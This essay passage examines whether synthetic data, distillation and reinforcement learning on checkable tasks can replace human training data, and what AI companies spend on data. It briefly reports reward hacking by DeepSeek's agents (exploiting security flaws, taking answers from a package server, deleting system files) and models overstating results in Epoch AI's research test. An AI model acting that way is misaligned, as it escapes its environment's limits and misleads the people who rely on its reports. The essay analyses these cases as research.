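Repetition alone made the text worth five to eight times its length, and rewriting multiplied that by three to five. At the two larger sizes, models trained on rewritten text did slightly better on average than models trained on the same amount of fresh human text.

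That last result depends on the tests as much as on the text. With 2 billion parameters, the model trained on rewritten text scored 47% on a set of common-sense questions, against 42% for the model trained on fresh text. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, it scored 54% against 56%. Training on web pages rewritten as questions and answers probably helps a model answer questions more than it helps it predict how ordinary prose continues.

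Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, used a stricter comparison. They measured loss on ordinary web text, so a model couldn't gain from practising the format of a test, and their baseline repeated the original text with the stronger weight decay. They again started with 200 million tokens and had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rephrase each document up to 32 times. Rephrasing reduced loss as much as having 1.48 times as much real text would have, and the benefit had nearly levelled off by the 32nd version.

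They raised the figure to 1.64 by joining the versions of each document into one long "megadocument". Placing the original at the end worked best. They suspect this is because the original is more detailed than the rewritten versions, so predicting it from them is harder and teaches the model more. Inserting written-out reasoning between the parts of a document raised the figure to 1.80.

Training on a model's rewrites of a fixed corpus gets more out of it than repeating the original text, at least for small models. The size of the gain is less certain. Estimates range from about 1.5-fold to 5-fold, and much of the difference probably comes from the baseline each study used. A well-tuned baseline gets more out of repeated text, which leaves less for rewriting to add. If web-scale training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, a 1.5- to 1.8-fold gain would postpone the exhaustion of human text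 by five to eight months, and a 3.4- to 5.2-fold gain would postpone it by about 17 to 23 months.

Rewriting also takes compute. Llama wrote about 3.7 billion tokens for the 32 versions, which by the usual rule of thumb took around ten times as much computation as training the small model on the real text alone. This ratio should fall as the model being trained gets larger, because the rewriting model doesn't have to grow with it. Kang and colleagues found that a generator with 8 billion parameters produced better training text than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion was no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes worse. Developers already have enough compute to rephrase text in bulk. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares prompts, generators and source texts, and uses the best combination to produce a public dataset of 486 billion tokens.

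### Less data needed, or more data supplied?

In both of the 2026 studies, the rewriting model had learned from far more text than the small corpus, so some of the benefit could have come from knowledge outside that corpus. A frontier company couldn't count on this, because its rewriting model would have learned from much the same text as the model it was training.

Some evidence suggests that outside knowledge isn't the main cause. When Yu and Xiong rewarded the rewriting model for faithfulness, rewriting closed 79% of the gap between repeated text and fresh text. It closed only 39% when they removed that reward, which left the model freer to add material. In the megadocument study, Kim and colleagues made the student five times larger while keeping the same generator. The larger student gained more from the generated text, but it should have gained less if the generator were mostly passing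 on what it knew. Kim and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 improved on a test of factual knowledge by training on its own rephrased versions of the source documents.

None of this fully separates the two effects. Even a perfectly faithful rewriting model needs a good command of language, which it learned from other data, and the larger student was still smaller than its generator. Training the generator only on the small corpus would be a cleaner test, but the resulting model would be too weak to follow instructions.

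Kim and colleagues came closest to that test in 2025 with self-distillation. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on the 200 million tokens, used it to generate text freely, and then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the real text and the first model's output. The new model was clearly better than the first. Since everything in the mixture came from the same 200 million tokens, the whole gain came from learning more from them.

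But self-distillation appears to have a low limit. One theory is that it works like a small ensemble, because the new model combines what the old one learned with what it learns itself. The 2026 study supports this, since a large ensemble of self-distilled models did no better than a large ensemble of ordinary ones, while rephrasing still improved large ensembles. Self-distillation used no outside help, and its gain was real but soon ran out. All the experiments with larger gains had some outside help.

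Automated researchers could look for ways to get more out of the same text without waiting for people. But rewriting can't recover what the source leaves out, such as the steps used to make a finished spreadsheet. A model could write out those steps only if it had already learned them elsewhere.

### Why distillation does not raise the frontier by itself

Distillation works well for a company that is behind. Its model may lack skills that a competing model has, and the competing model's answers show those skills in a clean and concentrated form. The leading company has no better model to copy. If it successfully trains a new model to imitate its current best one, the new model will be about as good as the current one.

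Such a copy can still be useful, because it may take much less compute to run. In the 2025 study, Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight models into a single model with an eighth of the parameters, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over an ordinary model of that size. The smaller model would rightly count as software progress in a growth model, but someone has to produce the better teacher first, using the same limited chips. A loop that relied on distillation alone would reduce the compute needed to run its AI researchers, up to a point, but would not make them more capable.

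A company can get around this by spending more computation on each answer, which makes the teacher better than any single model. It can combine several models, or let one model think for a long time, and then train the next model to give the improved answer straight away. Another round can then start from the new model. Forethought calls this iterated distillation and amplification, and describes it as a way to construct data of higher than human quality. The distilled ensemble is a small example of one round.

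Gains from successive rounds keep accumulating only if the extra computation keeps finding better answers. Averaging more models helps less and less, and a model that reasons for longer can reach a wrong answer, which the next model would then learn. In mathematics and programming, a developer can catch many of these mistakes by scoring the attempts automatically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists strategic planning and forming scientific hypotheses among the areas where answers are hard to verify and errors could therefore compound from one generation of models to the next. Much of the judgement that AI research requires is similarly hard to verify.

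## Experiments in which models learn from tasks that can be checked

When a computer can check answers, a model's mistakes do much less harm because the developer can discard them. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of mathematics problem 5% of the time. If it attempts one of these problems 100 times, it will get the answer right about five times. Those five attempts form a small dataset with no wrong answers, which is better than anything the model can reliably produce.

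RL turns those attempts into training. In one common method, called GRPO, each attempt gets a weight:

weight = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, the average score in this example is 0.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. Each success has a weight of about 4.4 and each failure a weight of about −0.23, so training makes the successful lines of reasoning much more likely and the failed ones slightly less likely. Once the model solves these problems half the time, the developer can move on to harder ones, including some the model almost never solved before.

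Moving on too early wastes the attempts, since the model learns nothing when all of them fail. With 100 attempts, that happens less than 1% of the time at a success rate of 5%, but about 90% of the time at a rate of 0.1%.

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by trial and error can take two dozen divisions, but one multiplication confirms that they are 89 and 97. Setting the problem is also easy, because it only requires picking two primes and multiplying them. A model can therefore set problems that it usually fails to solve. Developers make programming tasks in a similar way. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that inserts bugs into working code and writes a matching bug report. The model in training has to fix the bug, and the developer already has a version that works. The system in *Envs-FORGE* (2026)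 writes each task with a solution and tests, and keeps the task only if the solution passes.

### Better answers from longer thinking

Iterated distillation and amplification works only if longer thinking gives better answers for the next model to learn from. An experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The team behind it told Scientific American that they had extended the model's thinking time from minutes to hours and that the gains were surprisingly large.

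Without a checker, extra thinking can also make answers worse. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and its errors are independent. The majority answer from 101 attempts will be right about 98% of the time, so it makes good training data. If the model is right 40% of the time, the majority answer will be right only about 2% of the time.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the best-known system to pass human level with a loop of this kind. It started with only the rules of a board game, such as chess or Go, and played against itself. Before each move it searched through many possible continuations, and the move it then chose was usually better than the one its network would have picked without searching. DeepMind trained the network to predict these moves and the winner of each game, which made later searches better. AlphaZero needed no data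 from human games, but it could use the rules to simulate the game perfectly, and every game had a definite result. Most work lacks both advantages.

DeepMind later adapted the method to mathematics. According to ZME Science's *DeepMind AI Matches Top Students in Solving Math Olympiad Problems*, its AlphaProof system and a separate geometry system together earned 28 of 42 points at the 2024 olympiad, a silver-medal score. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step. There were too few problems in Lean to train on, so DeepMind trained another network to translate about a million human-written problems into Lean. Many translations were imperfect, but even a mistranslated problem is a precise statement that a system can try to prove. The method still depended on people to supply the original problems.

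### Models that set their own tasks

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model both set problems and solve them. The model writes a short Python program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. The same model then has to work out a missing part: the output, an input that would produce a given output, or a program that fits a set of examples. Python checks the answer. For setting a task, the model gets a reward of 1 minus its success rate at solving it, or zero if it always or never solves it. The reward is therefore 0.95 for a task it solves 5% of the time and 0.5 for one it solves half the time.

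Zhao and colleagues trained a coding model with 7 billion parameters this way, and its average score on programming and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on problems that people selected. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although this training used only coding tasks.

"Absolute zero" describes only this stage of training, however. The base model had already learned from a large amount of human text and code, and the results depended heavily on that model. The same procedure added 13.2 points to a larger coding model but only 3.2 to Llama 3.1, a general model with 8 billion parameters.

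In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes entire RL environments. It programs a game with several turns and a scoring rule, and writes a hint for the player. The model then plays the game with and without the hint. If it wins 65% of the time with the hint and 30% without, the game is probably possible to win but not yet easy, and the model earns a reward for the 35-point difference. The reward is also higher for games that the model wins between 40% and 60% of the time.

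A 30-billion-parameter model's average score on eight tests rose from 50.2 to 58.3. The same model reached 53.0 after training in a fixed set of environments that people had built, and also after training in a fixed set written by GPT-5.5, a stronger model. The comparison with GPT-5.5 changes several things at once, but it suggests that a model can improve through tasks it sets itself even without a better model to copy, as would be the case at a frontier company.

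Liu and colleagues also found that the model needed human writing to keep its games varied. For each new game, it read a passage from a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science documents. Without the documents, it once wrote the same maze game 41 times in a row. By one measure, 100 of the games it wrote without them contained only about four distinct ones, compared with 68 with them. The average also reached only 53.5 without the documents, and performance peaked early and then declined.

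The documents mostly supplied subjects for games, so an AI company might be able to use the human writing it already has instead of collecting more. But the main run generated about 2,400 games, fewer than the number of documents, so it couldn't show how long a fixed set of documents would last.

### Environments built in bulk

Other systems generate environments that look more like office work. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, gave GPT-5 the names of 100 popular websites and had it invent 1,000 online services, such as shops and travel agencies. For each service, GPT-5 wrote ten tasks, a database, the tools for using it and code to check the result. Each environment took about 2,000 lines of code and cost less than a dollar.

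Training an 8-billion-parameter model in about half of these environments raised its score on a test of software tool use from 53.8 to 65.9. Most of the improvement was on easy tasks, where the score rose 26.7 points, compared with 1.1 points on the hardest. GPT-5 was also much more capable than the models being trained, so the experiment doesn't show that a frontier model could improve itself this way.

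Evidence from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is more relevant here. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that an AI agent built 1,827 environments for general tasks, and that the company made tens of thousands more from problems that programmers had reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that by September 2026, several agents shared the work of making each coding task. One chose a starting point in an existing project and planned the task, and another set it up and removed traces of the answer. Several more then attempted the task while an inspector agent looked for errors and ways to cheat, and a repair agent fixed what the inspector found. DeepSeek also trained its model to write better tasks by rewarding difficulty and correctness.

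DeepSeek used no new training methods after pretraining and attributes "essentially all" of the gains at that stage to better data and environments. This fits Minqi Jiang's 2023 prediction in The Gradient's *Software²* that research effort would shift from designing models towards generating data for them. But DeepSeek didn't base this attribution on a controlled experiment. It also increased the computing power it used for RL, and its scores kept rising as it did so.

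*Tev* (2026) cites a finding that more environments don't help unless the developer controls their difficulty. In *Tev*'s own method, a coding agent writes a program that generates environments, and people review the program. The program can then produce more environments without using a model.

| System | What AI makes | What people supply, beyond the base model's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Short Python tasks | Three types of task and one trivial example program |
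| Liu and colleagues | Games | 15,000 documents and six categories of skill |
| Wang and colleagues | Simulated online services | 100 website names |
| *Tev* | Programs that generate environments | A review of each program |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Coding tasks and imitations of office software | Public code, and records of work and failures from staff and partner companies |

DeepSeek's system, the only commercial one, used the most human material because DeepSeek needed records of real work to learn which tools people use and where its model fails at ordinary jobs. AI did most of the work of building the tasks, but much of the range of tools and jobs they covered still came from people.

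### More dependable, or more capable?

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing ones more dependable. They often test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If training raises a model's success rate on a single attempt at a problem from 5% to 90%, the model already had a 99.4% chance before training of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts.

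*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics. The trained versions did better when given a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise concludes that the usual RL methods mostly preserve, rather than expand, the set of problems a model can solve.

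Part of the base models' advantage may come from lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that pass@k gives credit for a right answer even when the reasoning is wrong. When the reasoning also had to be correct, RL helped at every number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that although ordinary RL can't learn from problems the model never solves, a suitable curriculum can take the model beyond its original limits.

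Greater reliability would still matter in a software-driven explosion. A model that needs one attempt instead of 20 does about 20 times as much useful work on the same chips. In Tadepalli's terms, this is a gain in efficiency, but his version of the growth model also requires gains in capability.

### Mathematics beyond human level

Mathematical results from 2026 are strong evidence that AI can pass human level in a field where software can check the work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* lists the main ones. In May, an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. On November 20, Levent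 Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day.

The developers have disclosed much less about the training. OpenAI says the unit distance result came from a general-purpose reasoning model that wasn't trained specifically for mathematics or built to search for proofs. Its training could still have included a large amount of mathematics. OpenAI similarly said it had developed its 2025 olympiad model with general-purpose RL, and The Decoder reported criticism that the company hadn't revealed the training data or the cost.

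In Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof, reported in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. So the proof shows what Claude can do with a mathematician's guidance, but not how much of that ability came from RL, human mathematics or long thinking on this problem.

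The checker's role is also ambiguous. A model can produce thousands of flawed arguments along with one that Lean accepts, and keep only that one, even if its training never used Lean. But a developer can then train the next model on any new proof found this way, so these results support Davidson's view that models can exceed the human-quality ceiling, at least in mathematics.

They also make it harder to believe that RL only brings out what people already know, though perhaps not equally. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said that an earlier OpenAI proof, of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, combined many ideas that people had already toyed with. His first impression of the full proof was that it was completely different.

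### Does the skill transfer?

Skills learned from checkable tasks transfer unevenly, even to other checkable tasks. The model that Liu and colleagues trained on games gained 18 points on generated mathematics puzzles, 5 on difficult science questions and about 1 on competition mathematics. When they trained it to use software tools instead, it gained 13.9 points on the test that most resembled its training environments and 3.6 on the one that least resembled them.

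These tests are all scored automatically, so they provide little evidence about work that is hard to check. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring such work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for each of the other two leading models in its table.

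AI is therefore improving quickly at work that a program can't easily grade. The index doesn't show why. Developers might have paid for demonstrations of similar projects or built environments that resemble them. The improvement would be good evidence of transfer only if developers had left such work out of training.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. The index doesn't contradict this, because a model can get much better at freelance work while its mathematics improves even faster. Claude failed on more than half of the projects in the same month it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

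Davidson thinks the transfer of learning methods matters more than the transfer of skills. In the Forethought essay, he points out that a network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method worked for both. If automated researchers used checkable tasks to discover a better learning method, it might also work for other tasks. This is plausible, but the automated researchers would first need enough research judgement to find such a method.

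### When the checker is wrong

A checker that sometimes accepts bad work does more damage as tasks get harder. Suppose, as an invented example, that it wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts:

| Model's true success rate | Share of passed attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 5% | 16% |
| 0.5% | 67% |

On the hardest tasks, most of the attempts the model learns from would be wrong. Training also makes whatever passed more likely, so if the bad attempts passed because of a trick, the model will use that trick more often, which is called reward hacking. A supply of harder tasks therefore needs better checkers too, and if those become steadily more difficult to build, β_Q is higher in the worked model.

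DeepSeek often saw reward hacking. During RL training, some agents exploited recently disclosed security flaws and obtained answers from a server meant to supply software packages. Others deleted system files, usually crashing the environment. DeepSeek restricted the agents' network access and counted a crash as a failed attempt.

A model can also learn a bad habit from a reward without cheating. Wang and colleagues penalised their models for badly formed tool calls, and the 8-billion-parameter model became worse at recognising when it shouldn't use a tool. They think the reward was probably responsible, because it always encouraged tool use.

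The gain from training depended heavily on the checker. Training with an AI judge that read only the record of the attempt raised the model's tool-use score by 1.6 points. For the same model, the gain was 6.2 points with code that inspected the database and 12.1 with a judge that saw both the record and the code's results. Code alone sometimes rejected good work when the environment had a fault, and the judge alone couldn't check whether the database had changed.

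Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but people still have to check that the statement expresses the intended problem. Experts can do this once for a famous conjecture, but if AI generates millions of problems, another AI will have to do it.

### Which parts of AI research can be checked

Developers can check much of AI research with clear tests, such as whether a program runs, whether a new version is faster, or whether a new training method reaches the same loss with less compute. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi quotes the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything with a definite test, including making AI better at making AI.

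The work of making training data can also be partly checked. Liu et al. and DeepSeek both rewarded a model for writing useful tasks, so automated researchers could get better at supplying data by practising. In the worked model, AI could improve Q as well as A this way. The approach works best when the goal is a skill with its own test, such as programming. A developer who wants tasks that teach research judgement needs a way to measure whether that judgement has improved.

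A clear test can still take a lot of compute. Checking a proof in Lean requires no training run, but the only sure way to learn whether an architecture works at large scale is a large training run, which takes scarce chips.

Choosing a research direction is harder to check, because the result may take months to appear and depends on how well researchers carried out the work. Getting one set of scores for 100 attempts, as in the earlier example, would mean running 100 research projects. Developers can avoid some of that work by asking a model to predict the outcomes of past experiments. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems are sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed and which next steps are worth taking. But past experiments cover only the ideas that someone chose to try, and they become less useful as AI moves on to untested methods.

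## What AI companies spend on data, and how much of the work AI does

AI companies still buy large amounts of training data from people, even for programming, where a computer can check much of the work. Their spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year within about two years, according to Transformer. They rarely disclose the amounts, so the best evidence comes from the firms that sell the data.

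Mercor, which hires professionals to write demonstrations and judge models' answers, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% came from companies that develop AI models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026) relays these figures from The Information, which got them from a financial document. By June, Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year. Forethought cites reports that a competitor, Surge AI, takes in around $1 billion. The six largest Chinese AI companies spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes report relayed in *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026).

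Data vendors' revenue overstates how much expert work goes into the leading models because, as Forethought points out, it includes the vendors' margins, work by non-experts and sales to other kinds of customer. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or roughly $410 million for the half-year. But vendors' revenue leaves out the data that AI companies make themselves, and one founder told Barber and Denain that companies had recently brought much more of this work in-house.

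Compute costs far more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* (2026). Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. If Mercor's revenue stays at its June level for the rest of 2026, its 2026 total will be at least 2.6 times its 2025 total. So spending on data may be growing almost as fast as spending on compute. But one vendor's revenue is weak evidence, because Mercor could have taken customers from its competitors. Bradley's proposal to model data by the growth of spending would need better spending figures than these.

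Ryan Greenblatt, now chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that AI companies spend 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data (*Ryan Greenblatt*, an August 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel). The available figures for Anthropic roughly fit this. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that the company was considering spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the next twelve months, or about $500 million per half-year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the company spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, about 12 times that half-year figure. However, Anthropic may not have followed the plan, and RL environments are only one kind of data.

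Anthropic's accounts for 2025 give a more certain but much looser upper limit on its data spending. Its operating expenses were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). The remaining $5.3 billion covered data, salaries, marketing and everything else.

*Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, by ddkang, gives a contrary estimate. The comparison depends heavily on which compute is counted. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at around $5 billion, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs for its released models. Scale AI, a large data vendor, had revenue of about $870 million from all its customers that year. Data could therefore cost more than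 the final training runs but much less than all research compute.

The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, basic research and synthetic data, but Epoch AI doesn't give separate figures for them. Transformer mentions guesses that generating data takes around 20% of compute, but doesn't name their source. If that share applied to Anthropic's research compute, running models to generate data would account for about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2026, more than double the planned spending on RL environments. Even a 10% share would slightly exceed that planned spending.

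### How people make demonstrations and environments

Demonstrations are fairly simple to commission. According to press reports cited by Forethought, OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models in a project named Mercury. Mercor has more than 30,000 contractors, including doctors, lawyers and programmers. They earn up to $100 an hour, according to Business Insider figures in Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026). Some train models in Japanese or financial analysis, and specialists in internet memes have trained Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

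An RL environment takes more steps to build. The builder sets up the software, writes the tasks and graders, and then tests them for reward hacking. One founder told Barber and Denain that this testing takes many rounds. If the model never solves a task, a second expert may have to attempt it without seeing the answer, to check that it can be solved. Mechanize, a start-up in San Francisco, builds environments in which models add features to software or debug unfamiliar code. In a test it released in May 2026, a model has 24 hours to write a program that imitates a Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console, according to 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026).

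The last column below gives rough estimates of working time, based on the prices Barber and Denain collected. The estimates assume that two-thirds of the price goes to the people who do the work, as at Mercor, and that they earn $100 an hour.

| Item | Reported price | Hours of work it could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Typical task | $200 to $2,000 | 1 to 13 |
| Unusually complex programming task | $20,000 | 130 |
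| Copy of a website | $20,000 | 130 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product, such as the messaging program Slack | $300,000 | 2,000 |

On these assumptions, a typical task takes an expert between an hour and two days, and copying a complex product takes about a year of one person's work. A team could finish sooner, and the finished copy might support hundreds of tasks.

Records of ordinary work also sell well. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人, reports that a record of one user's actions sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of someone doing a work task can sell for around 10,000 yuan. When the founder of a profitable app company asked a friend at DeepSeek for technical advice, the friend suggested that he stop making products and sell data instead.

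People in the industry disagree about what limits the supply. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies, told Transformer that expertise itself is scarce. His company makes tasks that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Few people are good enough at such attacks to design the tasks, and McIntyre warns that a builder who goes too fast will "just produce slop". Both could be right, since many more people are good at accounting than at attacking AI systems.

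Checking is a problem even for well-known tasks. OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming ability, and a check of 138 of the test's tasks found serious faults in 59.4% of them, according to 硅星人.

Companies that sell environments benefit commercially when people believe that good ones are scarce. Mechanize estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task they use in RL training. If so, a cheap but useless task wastes more money than it saves. That may be true, but it also helps Mechanize sell its environments. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the earlier statistical studies of algorithmic progress in vision and language, was the company's chief executive. Its investors include Patel, who thinks that data from human experts underlies most of today's AI progress.

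In August 2026, Business Insider reported that Google was negotiating a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion. The start-up had about 35 people, according to *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026). Under the reported terms, Google would hire some of the staff and license the technology non-exclusively. Google had completed the deal by 12 September, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购* (2026), and Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August. Patel had cited the reported price as a sign of how much AI companies value expert data, but Google seems to have paid mainly for a small team that knows how to build good environments, rather than for the time of thousands of experts.

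### The part that AI already does

Greenblatt thinks this kind of know-how matters more than the number of experts. He thinks RL environments are much better than in 2024 mainly because developers have learned which ones to build, and because they use "huge amounts of AI labor" to build them. He doubts that AI would be much worse at AI research without the last two doublings of expert-made data. He doesn't work for an AI company, so this is an outsider's judgement, but it fits what DeepSeek has published about agents that plan, build, test and repair its coding tasks.

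AI also does much of the grading. Where no simple test exists, a language model often marks each attempt against a list of criteria. The results are more mixed when AI does the building. A researcher at an AI company complained to Barber and Denain that many AI-written copies of websites are too buggy to use because people don't check them properly.

AI probably also does some of the work that companies pay people to do. One researcher asked how anyone could make sure that contractors weren't "just using LLMs". 硅星人 mentions rumours that some vendors get experts to put their names to synthetic data. To the extent that this happens, spending on people overstates what people contribute.

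Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes more broadly in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that many of a researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data, reading through it and launching experiments, take a few hours each, and that AI can now work alone for that long. None of these accounts gives a percentage for AI's share of the work.

Automated research could also produce data as a by-product. Greenblatt suggests that a developer could pick out the experiments its AI researchers had run that turned out well, then turn them into RL environments or train on the records directly. This might supply examples of research judgement, which are scarce today, at little extra cost because the experiments would have run anyway. But it would supply few examples of decisions about the largest experiments, since a company can afford only a few of those.

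### Tests of agents that improve other models

PostTrainBench comes close to testing whether AI can do this work by itself. An agent has to fine-tune a small open model to score as high as possible on a given benchmark. The test uses four models and seven benchmarks in subjects including mathematics, programming and medicine. By April 2026, the best agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had reached average scores of 25 to 28%, according to Clark. The developers' own fine-tuned versions of the models averaged 51%.

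Clark describes this as about half of the improvement that people achieved, but that would be right only if the models scored close to zero before fine-tuning. If they had started at 10%, for example, the agents would have achieved between 37 and 44% of that improvement. The comparison is also uneven, because the developers presumably had far more time and compute but were making general-purpose assistants, whereas each agent had to raise only one score. Better data and better training settings both raise the score, so the result doesn't show how well the agents handled data. Newer models have scored higher than both agents.

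AI has outperformed people at speeding up the code that trains a small language model, a task that doesn't involve choosing data. In Anthropic's test of this task in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the code 52 times faster on average. Anthropic expects a human researcher to need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

Inventing a training method has proved much harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI reported a test in which two models tried to match a recent human-invented method they hadn't seen. They ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

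These tests give little support to the idea that AI can automate work on algorithms but not work on data. The agents did best at speeding up code, less well at fine-tuning, and worst at inventing a method, which is algorithmic work. This ranking is rough because the tests used different models and measures of success. Still, a forecaster who expects automated researchers to improve A but not Q in the worked model would need a reason other than these results.

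### Choosing data by experiment

Greenblatt mainly argues that a developer can test a choice of data by training on it. He describes the improvement in web datasets since OpenWebText as closer to an algorithmic improvement, because researchers can study it with some chips and no human experts. They train a small model on each version of a dataset and keep the version that gives the best results. The web has also grown since 2019, but Greenblatt thinks better selection and processing mattered much more.

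AI companies already test the data they buy in a similar way. According to 硅星人, they train with and without a supplier's data to measure its effect, and they blacklist suppliers whose data turns out to be very poor. Automated researchers could run many more of these comparisons than people do.

The compute for these tests is a more serious limit. One of today's largest training runs uses as much compute as ten million runs of 10^19 operations, the largest size in Patel and Han's experiment, so small tests take very little compute by comparison. But the best filter for a small model is too strict for a large one, so a dataset chosen using small tests can be the wrong one for a large model. The compute for one of the largest training runs is enough for only 1,000 tests at 10^23 operations, or a single test at full scale. Automated researchers could test several sizes and extrapolate, but their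 predictions for the largest size could be wrong.

RL tasks are expensive to test. If Mechanize's estimate is right, training on a batch of 1,000 tasks costs $2.4 million in compute, which is usually more than the price of the tasks themselves. A developer can try a sample first, but a small sample may not show whether the skills a model learns transfer to other work.

Greenblatt accepts part of this objection. He thinks decisions about very large experiments are probably the hardest part of AI research to verify, because a company gets only a few tries. He answers that a company can train smaller models more often, giving up some performance to get more attempts. He also expects most improvements to add up without interfering, so researchers can test them separately. Patel and Han's later results count somewhat against this, because the gains from newer data and newer recipes overlapped.

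### A hard limit or a cheap convenience

Greenblatt takes data's small share of spending as a sign that expert data isn't the main driver of progress. Patel replies that oil is only about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. He thinks it would have been very difficult to make GPT-3.5 better at programming without human experts. The oil comparison is a fair objection to judging importance by spending, but it applies equally to Patel's use of the price of Mechanize.

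A company may spend heavily on experts even if AI is almost as good at making training tasks. In an invented example, an expert's task costs $1,000, an AI-made task costs almost nothing, and training on either costs $2,400 in compute. The expert's task is the better buy unless the model learns at least 71% as much from the AI-made one. If it learns 70% as much, the company will keep paying experts, even though losing them would reduce what the model learns from the same compute by only 30%. The company would also pay experts if the model learned nothing from AI-made tasks, so its accounts might look the same in both cases.

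Greenblatt proposes a more informative experiment that would compare two post-training pipelines. A current model would build the first using the best current methods, internet data and very little help from experts. The second would use 2024 methods and a great deal of expert data. He expects the first to do quite well. However, the experiment would have to rule out simple copying, because the model that builds the first pipeline has already learned from expert data and could pass on what it learned. A stricter version would test whether the model trained by the first pipeline could surpass the model that built it.

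## The dispute over data that only the world can supply

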